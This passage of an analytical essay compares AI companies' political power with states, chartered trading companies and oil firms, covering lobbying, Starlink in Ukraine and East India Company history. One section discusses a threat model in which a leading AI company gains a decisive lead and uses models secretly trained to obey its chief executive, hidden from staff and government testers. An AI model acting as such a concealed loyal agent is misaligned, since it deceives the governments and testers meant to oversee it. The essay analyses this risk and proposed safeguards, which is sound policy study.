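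Abiri argues that it rests on three false assumptions: that a technological lead will last, that regulation greatly slows companies down, and that a faster but less regulated industry makes the country safer. He disputes the first by pointing out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 percent to 2 percent in thirteen months. The US government more recently estimated that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind, which suggests a larger but still short gap. But an eight-month lead could matter a great deal if the leader can use its AI to develop the next model faster.

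Abiri disputes the second assumption, arguing that well-designed rules often help innovation by reducing uncertainty. Much of the research on this concerns environmental regulation, so it may not apply to AI. He disputes the third by arguing that the rules companies want to avoid also protect against cyberattacks, biological weapons and AI systems that people can't control, so a country that drops them to get ahead of a rival exposes itself to these dangers.

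Companies could gain influence from the argument that regulation would help China, even if the argument is wrong. But American officials were worried about China's AI before the companies made this argument. Washington restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The companies probably used officials' existing fear of China to oppose regulation more than they created that fear. Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris in 2025 that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry", and it's hard to know whether he got this view from the companies or the other way around.

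The Senate's vote shows that the argument can fail completely. More than one side also uses it. Anthropic, for example, has cited the rivalry with China in asking for tighter controls on chip exports. Companies' discursive power would look weak if officials who accept the danger from China kept voting for AI safety rules.

### Would users defend an AI company?

Culpepper and Thelen argued that politicians feared the users of companies like Google and Facebook more than they feared losing the companies' investment. These companies employed relatively few people, and nobody expected them to stop investing in their services if they lost a fight over regulation. Culpepper and Thelen called the influence that comes from users "platform power" and thought that lobbying and the fear of lost investment couldn't fully explain the companies' influence without it. They argued that platform power requires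 people both to like a service and to depend on it. People depend on their electricity company but don't love it, so they want the state to control its prices. Lego lacks platform power because people can live without it, even if they love it.

Thelen discussed Uber in an interview with Good Authority, a political science site. The company had turned to its users for support in a dispute over drivers' rights in California. In 2020, Uber and its allies put a measure on the ballot to keep drivers from becoming employees, and it passed with about 59 percent of the vote.

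By August 2025, 55 percent of people in the United States used generative AI tools (Rubinton and Patro, 2026, *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth*). But a person who loses access to one chatbot can switch to another in minutes, so users might fight a law that made chatbots worse in general and still do nothing to help OpenAI in particular.

The votes against data centres don't settle the matter, because people can ban a data centre in their town and keep using ChatGPT. Italy provided a more direct test in 2023, when its data protection authority had ChatGPT blocked for about a month. OpenAI restored the service after adding age checks and clearer privacy information, so the regulator got much of what it wanted. This is consistent with Culpepper and Thelen's argument, since they expect users to have less influence over independent regulators than over elected politicians. A stronger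 counterexample to their argument would be an elected legislature that restricted a popular AI service and met no backlash.

### What happens when voters pay attention?

Users can also turn against a company. In 2013, the European Parliament was working on a data protection law that companies had lobbied hard over and the public had mostly ignored. The outcry over Snowden's revelations that year helped make the law much stronger. In 2018, after news that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained Facebook users' data, California's legislature passed a sweeping privacy law within a week. Culpepper and Thelen explain that such scandals lead people to think as citizens instead of consumers.

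In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Culpepper used the history of company takeover rules in Europe and Japan to argue that business does best when voters pay little attention, because officials then rely on companies' expertise and have little to gain by opposing them. Once an issue becomes prominent, a politician can win votes by taking on the companies.

Data centres became a prominent issue in 2026. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71 percent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on building new ones. Sherrod Brown, the state's new senator, called his opponent "the face of data centers" during the campaign. Ruddock notes that in Texas, the winning candidate for senator wanted to end the sales tax exemption for data centres, and the winning candidate for governor had demanded a moratorium.

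AI super PACs seem to have become cautious about contested general election races. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that the two big networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, but that by late October only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Their earlier spending may have worked against them. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) observed that the industry's money had made AI more visible to voters, and Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that Bores said much the same about the campaign against him.

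This evidence supports Culpepper, but it has limits. Democrats won control of Congress, and many Republicans would have lost regardless of what voters thought about AI. The ballot measures avoid this problem because they were only about data centres. But opponents tend to put such measures on the ballot where they expect to win, so 40 victories out of 41 probably overstate how hostile the whole country is. The Ohio poll covers only one state. The Senate voted against the ten-year ban more than a year before the elections, when data centres were a much smaller issue. Many state officials had opposed the ban to protect their own authority, which has little to do with public attention.

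Rules for AI models are more technical than a dispute over a building, and most voters don't follow them. Culpepper's theory implies that companies should have more success influencing such rules, and the RAISE Act is consistent with this. New York's legislature passed the bill in June 2025 with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Technology companies lobbied against it, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after negotiating changes that cut the maximum to $1 million. Six months later, Leading the Future's $8 million campaign against Bores drew national attention but did not change the law.

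## Do technology companies now rival states?

Ian Bremmer, a political scientist and founder of the consulting firm Eurasia Group, made the best-known case that some companies have become powers in their own right. He called the emerging order "technopolar", meaning that technology companies rival states in geopolitical influence. He first set out the idea in *The Technopolar Moment*, a 2021 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, and has since changed it considerably.

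### Bremmer's original thesis

Bremmer's main example was the aftermath of the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Facebook and Twitter removed President Trump from their platforms, and Amazon, Apple and Google stopped carrying Parler, a social network that rioters had used to organise. In *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?*, his summary of the essay, Bremmer stressed that the companies did this by choice, while Congress and the courts could do little.

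He argued that such companies have a kind of sovereignty over digital space, because they design it, own the servers and decide what users see. Their power grows as people move more of their lives online. Eurasia Group's *Technopolarity* (2023) adds that the companies supply more and more of the infrastructure that governments run on, such as cloud services and payment systems.

This is a loose use of the word "sovereignty", since Facebook sets the rules on its own site but under laws it can't change. Bremmer conceded much of this in 2021, when he wrote that companies exist only because states' laws create them, and that their data centres, money and staff are on some state's territory. He thought states had the means to restrain the companies but might not be willing or able to use those means.

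He also expected companies to use their power in different ways. Globalist companies, such as Apple, want governments to leave them alone so they can sell everywhere. Nationalist companies, such as China's Tencent, serve their home state. Techno-utopian companies have founders, such as Elon Musk, who look forward to technology replacing the nation state.

The essay ended with three possible futures. States might regain control, with the internet splitting along national lines and companies serving their home governments. Companies might win control of digital space and operate as a global force. Or states might lose their dominance altogether, leaving a technological elite to provide the public goods that governments now provide.

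### What Bremmer changed

In *The AI Power Paradox* (2023), Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman extended the thesis to AI. Suleyman had co-founded DeepMind and was then running another developer, Inflection AI. They argued that outside China a few companies decided what AI models could do and who could use them, and that only these companies understood most of what they were building. They also argued that governments were too slow to keep up, since the EU's rules for earlier digital technologies had taken a decade or more, and that Washington and Beijing had little wish to slow AI down because each feared the other would get ahead.

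They concluded that AI companies should attend international summits and sign agreements on AI alongside governments, though without the full rights of states. Suleyman headed one of these companies, so he had an interest in this proposal. They also predicted that for at least the next few years, a handful of businesses would largely determine the course of AI, whatever policymakers in Brussels or Washington did. But Washington was already influencing that course by controlling chip exports to China.

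By 2025, Bremmer thought none of his three futures had arrived. In *The Technopolar Paradox* (2025), he described a world divided between a "technopolar United States", where technology companies increasingly shape national policy, and a China whose government has taken full control of its technology companies. His focus had shifted from whether companies would rival states to the fusion of corporate and state power, which he worried open societies might not survive.

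He changed his mind partly because states had become more assertive. Export controls, subsidies and tariffs hurt companies like Apple and Tesla, which had relied on open markets, and helped companies with close ties to Washington, such as Microsoft and Palantir. He had also noticed that techno-utopian founders, who had once hoped to escape the state, now had good reason to capture it, because AI and space technology need government support to grow. Musk spent nearly $300 million helping Trump and other Republicans win the 2024 elections. Trump then put him in charge of an office that dismissed tens of thousands of civil servants and gained access to federal data systems.

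The revision brings Bremmer closer to Gilpin, who thought multinationals depend on a powerful home state. Bremmer writes that foreign governments hesitate to regulate American technology companies partly because Washington might retaliate. If so, some of the companies' power abroad comes from the American state.

The alliance between Musk and Trump also proved fragile, as Bremmer had warned it might. By July 2025 Musk had left his government role and was feuding with Trump in public. Trump threatened to cancel the contracts of Musk's companies, according to Reuters (2025). Musk threatened to retire the SpaceX spacecraft that carries American astronauts. He took the threat back, but NASA lawyers had already looked into whether it counted as notice to end the contract. Each man could seriously harm the other, and a company that had captured the state would not have needed to make such threats.

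### Starlink in Ukraine

Bremmer's leading example in 2025 was Starlink, the satellite internet service that Musk's company SpaceX runs. Two days after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the Ukrainian minister Mykhailo Fedorov asked Musk on Twitter for Starlink terminals. Musk answered within ten hours that the service was active in Ukraine.

Governments were more involved in SpaceX's service to Ukraine than it seemed. Reuters found that the company had been discussing the service with the US government before the invasion. Poland later bought about 25,000 Starlink terminals, roughly half of Ukraine's total, and paid for their subscriptions.

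In September 2022 Ukraine asked Musk for Starlink coverage in Crimea, which Russia had annexed in 2014, so that it could attack Russian warships with sea drones. Musk refused, saying he feared a major escalation. His biographer, Walter Isaacson, wrote that Musk had switched off existing coverage, but later admitted this account was flawed. Bremmer writes that the Pentagon also pressed Musk on Ukraine's behalf, unsuccessfully. If that is right, the case meets the four-part test's standard for independence, since Musk refused something his own government wanted.

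Reuters reported a more drastic decision from the same month. Three people familiar with the order said Musk told a senior engineer to cut coverage in areas including Kherson, where Ukrainian troops were advancing. At least a hundred terminals lost service. A Ukrainian military official said the troops failed to encircle a Russian position at Beryslav as a result. SpaceX called the report inaccurate but didn't say what was wrong with it.

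Ukraine eventually retook Beryslav and the city of Kherson, so the order seems to have delayed the advance without changing its outcome. It isn't clear that Musk was defying Washington. Some senior American officials shared his fear that Russia would use nuclear weapons, and Reuters could not establish whether they discussed the outage with him afterwards.

Kyiv had few options. Its officials made panicked calls to the Pentagon, which could explain little. They then praised Musk in public and looked for other suppliers, but Starlink's closest competitor, the European service OneWeb, had about 650 satellites in 2025, compared with Starlink's 7,900. Washington bought the service from SpaceX, and there is no public sign that it tried to compel the company.

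The Pentagon confirmed in June 2023 that it had hired SpaceX to provide communications for Ukraine (Defense News 2023). The first contract was worth $23 million and ran for about a year (The Japan Times 2024). A later contract expanded Ukraine's access to Starshield, an encrypted military version of Starlink, from 500 terminals to 3,000 (Bloomberg Government, *SpaceX Gets US Contract to Expand Ukraine's Access to Starshield*, 2024). That was only about 6 percent of the more than 50,000 terminals Ukraine had received by April 2025.

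Musk kept a good deal of discretion over the ordinary service. Early in 2026 SpaceX disconnected Russian troops at the request of Ukraine's defence ministry, according to 24 Канал's *Федоров рассказал подробности разговора с Маском, после которого россиянам отключили Starlink* (2026). By the account of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine needed permission from both Trump and Musk to use Starlink over Russian territory. In UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Sought Trump’s Approval to Use Starlink on Russian Territory, Zelenskyy Says*, he recalled asking Trump for approval that year after hearing that SpaceX was already willing, but Trump later told him that Musk had refused.

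In October 2026, Ukrainian drone operators found that their Starshield connections were failing at high speed, even though the US government was paying for the service. No one had warned them, and several missions failed, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian military says SpaceX restricted Starlink terminals without warning* (2026). Ukraine's relations with Washington were already very bad. The week before, the United States had reportedly threatened to stop sharing intelligence unless Ukraine stopped attacking Russian oil refineries.

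Musk said that the US government owned and controlled Starshield, and that the US military and "ultimately POTUS" decided any limits on it (Meduza, *‘Starshield systems are owned and controlled by the U.S. government.’*, 2026). Trump and his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, denied ordering the restrictions on Ukraine's access (EconoTimes, *Trump Says Starshield Is “Back” in Ukraine After Reported Service Limits*, 2026), and sources told CBS News that Musk had made the decision (*Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say*, 2026). SpaceX unlocked the systems more than a week after the first reports, following appeals from Zelensky to both the company and Trump (Hallas, *Starshield systems unlocked in Ukraine after military restrictions*, 2026).

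The public evidence doesn't show whether Trump gave the order or Musk acted alone. If Trump gave it, SpaceX was carrying out Washington's policy towards another country, as IBM did in the 1960s. If Musk acted alone, he controlled even a military service that his government was paying for. Either way, Starlink is strong evidence that a company can constrain a fairly large state at war, but much weaker evidence that the company could resist the United States, because Washington has never openly tried to overrule Musk about it.

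### The case against Bremmer

Stephen Walt, a professor of international relations at Harvard, replied to Bremmer's first essay within weeks. Boston Global Forum's *Big Tech Won't Remake the Global Order* (2021) reprints his main points. He argued that companies' privileges, such as limited liability, come from governments. The Chinese company Huawei suddenly could not get the chips it needed because a government had blocked the sales. States also control the legitimate use of force, and citizens of nearly every country are willing to fight for their country. In an emergency, Walt wrote, people turn to the government rather than call Apple's chief executive.

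Joel Mathis made a similar point in The Week's *Is Big Tech its own country?*, arguing that governments can break up companies but not the other way around, and that Facebook is unlikely to build roads, pay pensions or raise an army.

In *“Technopolarity” Is Not a Thing*, Daniel Drezner, a political scientist at Tufts University, reviewed the year after Bremmer's essay. He noted that China had tightened its control over its technology companies and that new American chip controls had gone ahead even though they hurt Apple and Intel. Musk had needed Saudi money to buy Twitter and had promised to follow the EU's rules for online platforms. Drezner concluded that people underestimate how much capital depends on the state. His evidence also included the collapse in the share price of Facebook's parent company, Meta, but the shares were back at record highs by early 2024.

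These replies work well against the idea that companies are becoming like states, but less well against the narrower claim that companies can decide matters of war and peace. When Fedorov messaged Musk, a government turned to a chief executive in an emergency, which is almost exactly what Walt thought wouldn't happen. SpaceX didn't need an army or loyal citizens to affect the fighting around Kherson, because an army was relying on its satellites.

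Comparing a company's market value with a country's GDP is poor evidence that companies rival states. Newman (2026), in *The table Carney wants a seat at?*, argues that companies are already geopolitical actors and notes that Nvidia's market value is only slightly below Germany's annual GDP. But market value is what investors would pay for all of a company's future profits, while GDP measures a single year's output. Newman's examples of governments relying on private AI and satellites are more persuasive, and Newman accepts that states still play an active role.

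### Could an AI company overpower a state?

Waltz said he would reconsider his theory only if companies came to rival the great powers. Ajeya Cotra, an AI safety researcher, thinks one company might. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, argues that AI could speed up AI research so much that a lead of a few months would become overwhelming. Her argument has five premises, the last of them implicit:

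1. The leading developers are only months apart today.
2. AI systems will greatly accelerate AI research.
3. The company in front will gain a decisive advantage before its competitors catch up.
4. It will be able to turn that advantage into power over governments.
5. No government will take control of the company first.

There is good evidence that the leading developers are closely matched. Cotra notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another for the last couple of years, and that customers can switch between their models fairly easily.

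The evidence on acceleration is more mixed. AI systems already do useful research work, so some acceleration is very likely. But experiments need compute, and a company that suddenly had ten times as many capable AI researchers would not have ten times as many chips. Research might still speed up greatly if the AI systems found ways to learn more from each experiment.

The size of the speed-up is important because it determines how much a lead is worth. If AI made research ten times faster at the leading company, for example, a three-month lead would be worth two and a half years of research at the old pace. But a competitor would reach the same point three months later and speed up too, unless the leader found a way to stop it. So Cotra's argument works only if the leader quickly gains a decisive advantage and keeps others from stealing its model or hiring its staff. Nobody has observed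 anything like this, and Cotra says it depends on how fast AI improves.

She describes two ways the company could turn its lead into power. In one, the police and armed forces have to rely on its AI because nothing else can protect them from equally advanced attacks. If the company had trained the AI to obey its chief executive, the government would in effect be relying on double agents. Starlink makes this dependence believable, and developers already need AI to find and fix software flaws before attackers use AI to exploit them. There is much less evidence about whether a company could hide such loyalties from its own staff and government testers.

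In the other scenario, the company keeps its best model to itself and uses it to develop weapons that could threaten the US military. A company can use a model internally in secret, as OpenAI did with GPT-4 before its release. Building weapons in secret would be much harder, because it takes factories, materials and test sites. Most AI developers have none of these, though SpaceX, which owns xAI, already builds rockets.

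The most serious objection is that the state would intervene long before this. A reader called Linch commented on the essay that partial or full nationalisation was much more likely, and that the president's administration would control what AI systems are trained to value and when companies may release them. The US government could send armed officers to the companies' largest data centres. Its export order of June 2026 showed it is willing to use its legal powers over frontier AI.

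But a government would have to intervene in time. Officials mostly learn about unreleased models from the developers, so they might not notice a sudden acceleration for weeks or months. They might also hesitate to seize a company whose systems their own armed forces were using. As Linch pointed out, nationalisation would also leave the danger in place, because it would give a few officials the same power.

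Cotra proposes two rules to reduce the risk. Companies would have to offer for sale any model they use internally, and they would have to train their models to obey the law and not the company. An outside body would check that they complied. The first rule would make it much harder for a company to build a secret lead, and would let the government see what the best models can do. But it would also require a company to sell a model that could help someone build a weapon or break into a power grid, even when the company might have good reasons to hold it back.

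## What do the chartered trading companies show about private sovereign power?

From the seventeenth century to the nineteenth, several European companies had armies, courts and tax collectors. The historian Philip Stern coined the term "company-state" for companies with such powers. The most powerful was the English East India Company, which conquered much of India. The British government took 85 years to bring it fully under control, so writers who fear that governments will be too slow to control technology companies often cite this case.

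### What a charter granted

A company-state got its powers from a charter, in which a monarch or legislature created the company and set out what it could do. The charter gave the company a monopoly, so nobody else from the home country could trade in certain goods within a certain region. Without this protection, few investors would have risked their money on long voyages.

*Company-states and the creation of the global international system* (Phillips and Sharman, 2020) describes the governing powers that came with the monopoly. Company-states could found colonies, run civil and criminal courts, mint coins, collect taxes and defend their trade by force. They could also sign treaties and go to war with rulers outside Europe. The Hudson's Bay Company, which traded furs in what is now Canada, could build forts and raise an army, but it needed permission to fight a European power.

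The English Company acquired its powers over several decades. Its charter of 1600 gave it a monopoly on English trade east of the Cape of Good Hope and let it make laws and punish offenders, provided the laws didn't conflict with England's. *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty* (Srivastava, 2022) traces the later grants. In 1661 the Company gained the right to raise its own forces and choose their commanders. In 1669 it received Bombay from Charles II, and from 1677 it could mint money.

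### From trading company to ruler of Bengal

For its first century and a half, the Company was far weaker than the Mughal Empire, which ruled most of India, and traded with the emperor's permission. Then the empire began to break up. In 1756 the nawab (ruler) of Bengal, the Company's most important trading region, attacked its fort at Calcutta. Robert Clive recaptured the city for the Company and defeated the nawab at the Battle of Plassey in 1757. In 1765 the Mughal emperor gave the Company the *diwani*, the right to collect Bengal's taxes.

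Robert Clive told Parliament in 1769 that the East India Company had an army of 50,000 men and received between £5 million and £6 million a year. According to an essay by the historian William Dalrymple, reprinted by DT Next as *How the world's most powerful company was dismantled*, the army had grown to about 200,000 by 1803, roughly twice the size of the British Army. Dalrymple puts the Company's yearly spending in Britain alone at about £8.5 million near the end of the eighteenth century, a quarter of what the British government spent. For much of that century, its London headquarters had as few as 35 staff.

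*The Company-State* (Stern, 2011) argues that the East India Company was a kind of government long before the Battle of Plassey in 1757, because it already collected taxes, protected public health, founded colonies and made war. Historians used to say it became a government only after Plassey. The directors seem to have seen the Company as a government too. In 1689 they wrote to Bombay that revenue mattered as much as trade, because it would "make us a nation in India". But this was an ambition, and the Company could not then have ruled Bengal against the Mughals' wishes.

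The Company at first treated its governing powers as a privilege from the Crown, but after it conquered Bengal it increasingly claimed them as its own. Srivastava found this further change in the records of 16,740 meetings of the Company's directors and shareholders between 1678 and 1795. When the directors petitioned Parliament in 1698, they defended their "rights, privileges, and inheritances", but by the early 1770s they wrote only of rights.

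The wording of petitions is modest evidence, since lawyers choose words to win the case. Warren Hastings, who governed Bengal from 1772, argued more explicitly that the Company's authority over Benares, a territory it had acquired from a local ruler, rested on Mughal law and not on any act of Parliament.

### How Parliament took control

Parliament first wanted a share of the money. In 1767 the Company agreed to pay the government £400,000 a year, and the government let the Company keep Bengal's revenue. Within a few years the Company couldn't afford the payments. Wars and corruption had raised its costs, and Dutch smugglers had taken much of its tea trade in America. The Company's negligence also worsened a famine that killed perhaps a fifth of Bengal's people. In 1772, during a banking panic, the directors asked for a rescue.

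The government lent the Company £1.4 million in 1773 (Srivastava gives £1.5 million). In return, that year's Regulating Act gave Parliament a say in who governed the Company's territories, and Hastings became the first governor-general. The directors had said they would rather refuse the money than accept such terms. Parliament also resolved that the Company's military and civil powers "of right belong to the State". But the prime minister, Lord North, chose not to press the question of who owned Bengal, and left the monopoly alone because Britain profited from it.

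North's government also tried to help the Company sell its unsold tea. The Tea Act of 1773 let the Company ship tea directly to America, where it undercut local merchants, and that December protesters threw a cargo into Boston harbour. The act turned a company's financial trouble into a crisis for the state. Dalrymple writes that Britain lost thirteen colonies because of it, but that is too much to blame on one law, since the colonists had been fighting British taxes for years.

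The Regulating Act left the directors considerable independence. In June 1782 Parliament called on them to remove Hastings for imprisoning the raja of Benares. They agreed in August, but reversed the decision in October because the Company was at war and they thought they needed him.

Pitt's India Act of 1784 went further, setting up six government commissioners to supervise the Company's rule and forbidding it to pursue "schemes of conquest". Despite the ban, the Company made many of its largest conquests over the next two decades. Ministers share the responsibility, because by then they had a large say in who governed India. After Hastings came home in 1785, the politician Edmund Burke led his impeachment for abuses in India. The House of Lords acquitted Hastings in 1795 after a seven-year trial.

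In 1813 Parliament opened the India trade to other merchants, but the Company kept its monopoly on tea and on trade with China. Parliament ended that monopoly too in 1833, and from then on the Company stopped trading and only governed territory. In 1857 many of its Indian soldiers rebelled, and the war that followed killed hundreds of thousands of people. The Government of India Act of 1858 then transferred the Company's territory and army to the Crown. The Company closed in 1874.

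The Company's influence in Parliament helps explain the delay. Dalrymple says about 40 percent of members owned its shares. The Star's *AI is power-hungry in that other way, too* (2026) gives a lower figure for the 1770s, with nearly a quarter of the House of Commons holding Company stock or drawing its pay. By either figure, the Company was far better connected in Parliament than any AI developer is in Congress, yet Parliament passed the acts of 1773 and 1784 over its objections.

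The Company never used its army against the British government, even though that army was for a time larger than Britain's own. Its directors, many of its shareholders and its main market were in London, where Parliament and the courts could reach them. On the four-part test, the Company had capability, independence and a huge effect on other states. It also kept its governing powers for a century after Plassey, but could not hold on to them once Britain was determined to take them.

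### Why did company-states rise and fall?

In *Outsourcing Empire* (2020), Phillips and Sharman attribute the rise of company-states to the weakness of European governments. Around 1600, rulers wanted overseas trade and territory but lacked the money and officials to run them. Company-states could raise money from many investors and keep it for decades, so one lost ship didn't ruin them. They had their own soldiers, which made protection cheaper and more reliable. They also gave their agents abroad reasons to serve the company, for instance by letting them own shares or trade on their own account.

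The failures of imitators support this explanation. The kings of France, Denmark and Portugal founded similar companies but wouldn't give investors real control. French kings promised investors a monopoly, a role in management and safety for their capital, then broke every promise. Shares in the French companies were so unattractive that nobles could pay off fines by buying them.

Company-states declined when two of these conditions changed. Conquest gave them large populations to govern and larger wars to fight, and the costs outgrew the profits. Meanwhile, governments learned to rule at a distance. Phillips and Sharman emphasize better administration over new technology, citing salaried colonial officials chosen by competitive examination.

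The Dutch East India Company, founded in 1602, collapsed without a successful rescue. In the seventeenth century it had the strongest navy between East Africa and the Americas, and by the late eighteenth its governor in Batavia (now Jakarta) ruled more people than lived in the Netherlands. But for most of the eighteenth century it spent more on governing than it earned from trade, and by 1800 it was bankrupt. Mainly because of this insolvency, its territories became a colony under the direct rule of the Dutch government. Britain reached much the same arrangement through legislation.

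In the late nineteenth century, European governments tried to revive the company-state in Africa and the Pacific, sometimes copying the old charters word for word. Most of the new companies failed within a few years or lost money for decades. This is fairly good evidence that company-states needed more than a charter to succeed, and that they did well only while governments couldn't do the same work themselves.

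The historian David Armitage, reviewing *Outsourcing Empire* in the TLS (2021), objected that the people whom the companies ruled rarely appear in the book. This is a serious gap in the theory's account of 1858, because the Crown took over in response to an uprising by Indians. Better administration made direct rule possible but doesn't explain why Parliament acted that year.

### How similar are AI developers?

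Dalrymple thinks large technology companies are now in many ways as powerful as the East India Company at its height. He told TIME that when he proposed his book about the Company in 2013, he wrote that it had no modern equivalent. The Berkman Klein Center's *AI Raj* (2025) describes how the political scientist Allison Stanger makes the same comparison with AI companies in particular.

The comparison is weakest on delegated authority. No AI developer has a charter that lets it tax people, try them in court or sign treaties. Stanger's main example is the government office that Elon Musk ran in 2025, which exercised public power. But the president gave that power to Musk personally, and Musk had left within months. The lack of a charter also disadvantages governments. From 1793 Parliament renewed the Company's charter every twenty years, and it used the renewals of 1813 and 1833 to take away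 the monopoly. An AI developer has no charter to renew, so a legislature that wants to change the terms has to start the process itself.

AI developers don't govern territory either. The Company could tax millions of Bengalis whether or not they wanted anything it sold, while a developer has to persuade customers to pay and investors to cover its losses. Indy Johar, a designer quoted in P2P Foundation's *Company-State*, accepts this difference but argues that modern companies have a kind of "infrastructural" sovereignty, because governments and economies depend on systems the companies control. This is close to Strange's structural power. It can give a company great influence, but a government can reduce its dependence by finding another supplier, while Bengal's taxpayers could not choose whom to pay.

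The most obvious difference between the Company and technology companies is coercive force. Clifford, in *The state vs big tech (1)*, doubts an earlier comparison between the Company and Facebook because the Company's power came from large-scale violence. Dalrymple concedes that technology companies have no standing armies, but argues that armed forces increasingly depend on these companies. One of his examples is that in 2025 the US Army made executives from Meta, Palantir and OpenAI lieutenant colonels in its reserve. He sees this as companies gaining a position inside the state, but it could just as well be the state gaining a position inside the companies, since reserve officers are subject to military orders.

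Armitage suggested that SpaceX might be a closer descendant of the company-states than a private military contractor like Blackwater is. Terzi and Marcuzzi, in *SpaceX Is the New East India Company*, go further, writing that SpaceX operates beyond the reach of any sovereign. Starlink's role in Ukraine makes the comparison understandable, and SpaceX now also owns an AI developer. But SpaceX has its headquarters, launch sites and largest government customer in the United States. If Washington hasn't overruled the company, it is more likely because it depends on SpaceX than because it lacks the legal power.

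Distance protected the Company from oversight, because a letter to India and its reply took about ten months, long enough for a governor to start and end a war. American AI developers' data centres are mostly in the United States, where an official can visit one the same day but may still not know what is happening inside. After the act of 1784, the Company's directors wrote that they often couldn't discover what posts in India were really worth, so they left Hastings to work out which to cut. Governments that rely on developers for information about unreleased models have a similar problem. Phillips and Sharman's history suggests that hiring capable officials can do a lot to solve it.

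AI developers may come to resemble the Company most closely in their dependence on rescue. The Company was too important to British finance to be allowed to fail, and its need for money gave Parliament its first real chance to impose conditions. AI developers don't currently depend on a government bailout, but their need for outside capital could give Washington similar leverage if investors lost confidence. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, want the government to use such a moment to take ownership. The Tea Act shows the risk of lending instead, since a government that has lent a company money has a reason to help it earn enough to repay the loan.

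### Would it take 85 years again?

Parliament tightened its control over the East India Company from the Regulating Act of 1773 until the Crown took over in 1858, 101 years after the Battle of Plassey. Parliament was slow because many of its members profited from the Company, the Treasury wanted the Company's money, and Britain had no civil service ready to govern India. Parliament did not lack the legal power to act sooner, since it had asserted its authority over the Company's territories at the start.

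A modern government already has regulators, courts and emergency powers, so it could act against an AI developer much faster. But Stanger argues that private power is also growing faster, with centuries of change now compressed into months. Her evidence is mostly about Musk's government office, whose quick rise depended on the president's support, so it is weak evidence of how fast an AI developer could gain power against a government's wishes. Still, if AI capabilities change greatly within a year, a delay of two or three years could matter as much as several decades did in India.

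Government control also didn't end the abuses that had led people to demand it. Dalrymple notes that Britain went on exploiting India's economy after 1858 much as the Company had. He also points out that Parliament in 1773 was trying to restrain a company's violence, whereas in 2026 the Trump administration pressed Anthropic to remove its own limits on military use.

The people who suffered most under the Company had no vote in Britain, so Parliament could more easily delay acting. Americans who object to AI companies can vote against politicians who support them, but people in other countries that depend on American AI cannot, so they have less reason to expect the US government to act on their behalf.

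## What do the oil companies show about when states take control?

The large Western oil companies of the twentieth century are in some ways a closer precedent for AI developers than the East India Company. They had no armies and ruled no territory, but they controlled technology and markets that states depended on. Governments later nationalised most of the world's oil, meaning that they took ownership or control of it from private companies, with or without compensation. By 2012 state-owned oil companies controlled between 73 and 95 percent of the world's reserves, depending on the method of counting, according to Mahdavi (2014), in *Why do leaders nationalize the oil industry?*

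Most of these governments were host states that seized foreign-owned property. A government that nationalised OpenAI or Anthropic would probably be the company's home state, which changes the comparison a good deal.

### Vernon's obsolescing bargain

In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the Harvard economist Raymond Vernon argued that a foreign company's bargaining power is greatest before it invests. At that point it can still choose another country, and the host government usually can't do the work itself. Once the company has built wells and pipelines, it can't move them. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) calls such assets "hostages". The government can then raise taxes, demand shares or seize everything. Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain because the original terms go out of date.

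Suppose an oil field will cost $100 million to develop and will earn $200 million over its life, after running costs. The company could make a $40 million profit by investing that $100 million elsewhere, so it needs at least $140 million from the field. That leaves the government at most $60 million, or 30 percent of the earnings.

After the company has spent the $100 million, it can recover only what it could sell its equipment for if it left. If that is $10 million, the company will keep pumping for anything more than $10 million, so the government could now demand almost $190 million, or 95 percent.

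A government that did this would frighten off the next investor, and a company that expected it might never invest. Economists call this a hold-up problem. Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal, in *Host-MNC Relations in Resource-Rich Countries*, argue that a country can solve it by signing a treaty that stops it from changing the terms later. But they also show how a few poor countries signing could lead all the others to sign, which would leave them all worse off.

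### Mexico and Iran

The first big test of the companies' power came in Mexico in 1938. After a strike by oil workers, a labour board ordered the foreign companies to raise wages by $7.3 million a year and give the union more say over staffing. Mexico's Supreme Court upheld the order, but the companies refused to comply. On 18 March, President Lázaro Cárdenas announced that the government was taking over 17 British and American companies. The AP news agency put their investments at $400 million.

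The companies' wells were sunk investments, as Vernon's theory requires, but the theory doesn't explain why the companies let the dispute go so far. *The Empire Struck Back*, a study of the episode, argues that the American companies had little to lose because their Mexican fields were expensive and in decline. They also wanted to show unions in countries like Venezuela that they wouldn't give in. Threatening to seize assets gives a state little leverage when the owner no longer values them much.

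The companies retaliated with an embargo that halved Mexico's oil exports, according to the U.S. State Department's *Mexican Expropriation of Foreign Oil, 1938*. Nazi Germany became Mexico's main customer. Secretary of State Cordell Hull tried to punish Mexico by suspending American purchases of its silver, but backed down under pressure from the Treasury. President Roosevelt didn't want to push a neighbour towards the Axis powers, and once war began in Europe, his government pressed the companies to settle. In 1942, Mexico agreed to pay the American companies about $29 million. The British companies held out until 1947 and got $130 million.

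*The Empire Struck Back* attributes more influence to American sanctions than the State Department does, and concludes that Mexico paid more than the assets were worth. It also finds that the takeover gave Mexico control of its oil but raised neither the government's oil revenue nor the workers' wages.

Iran had a stronger financial motive. *The Role of Expropriation* (1981) describes how oil companies alone decided the price and output of Persian Gulf oil before the takeovers. Iran's oil belonged to the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company (now BP), which was majority-owned by the British government. Mahdavi calculated that Iran received about 27 percent of the revenue between 1943 and 1951, while Britain kept the rest. Iranian politicians knew that Venezuela had much better terms, but Britain refused to consider an equal split. In March 1951 Iran's parliament voted to nationalise the company, and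 Mohammad Mossadegh, who had led the campaign, soon became prime minister.

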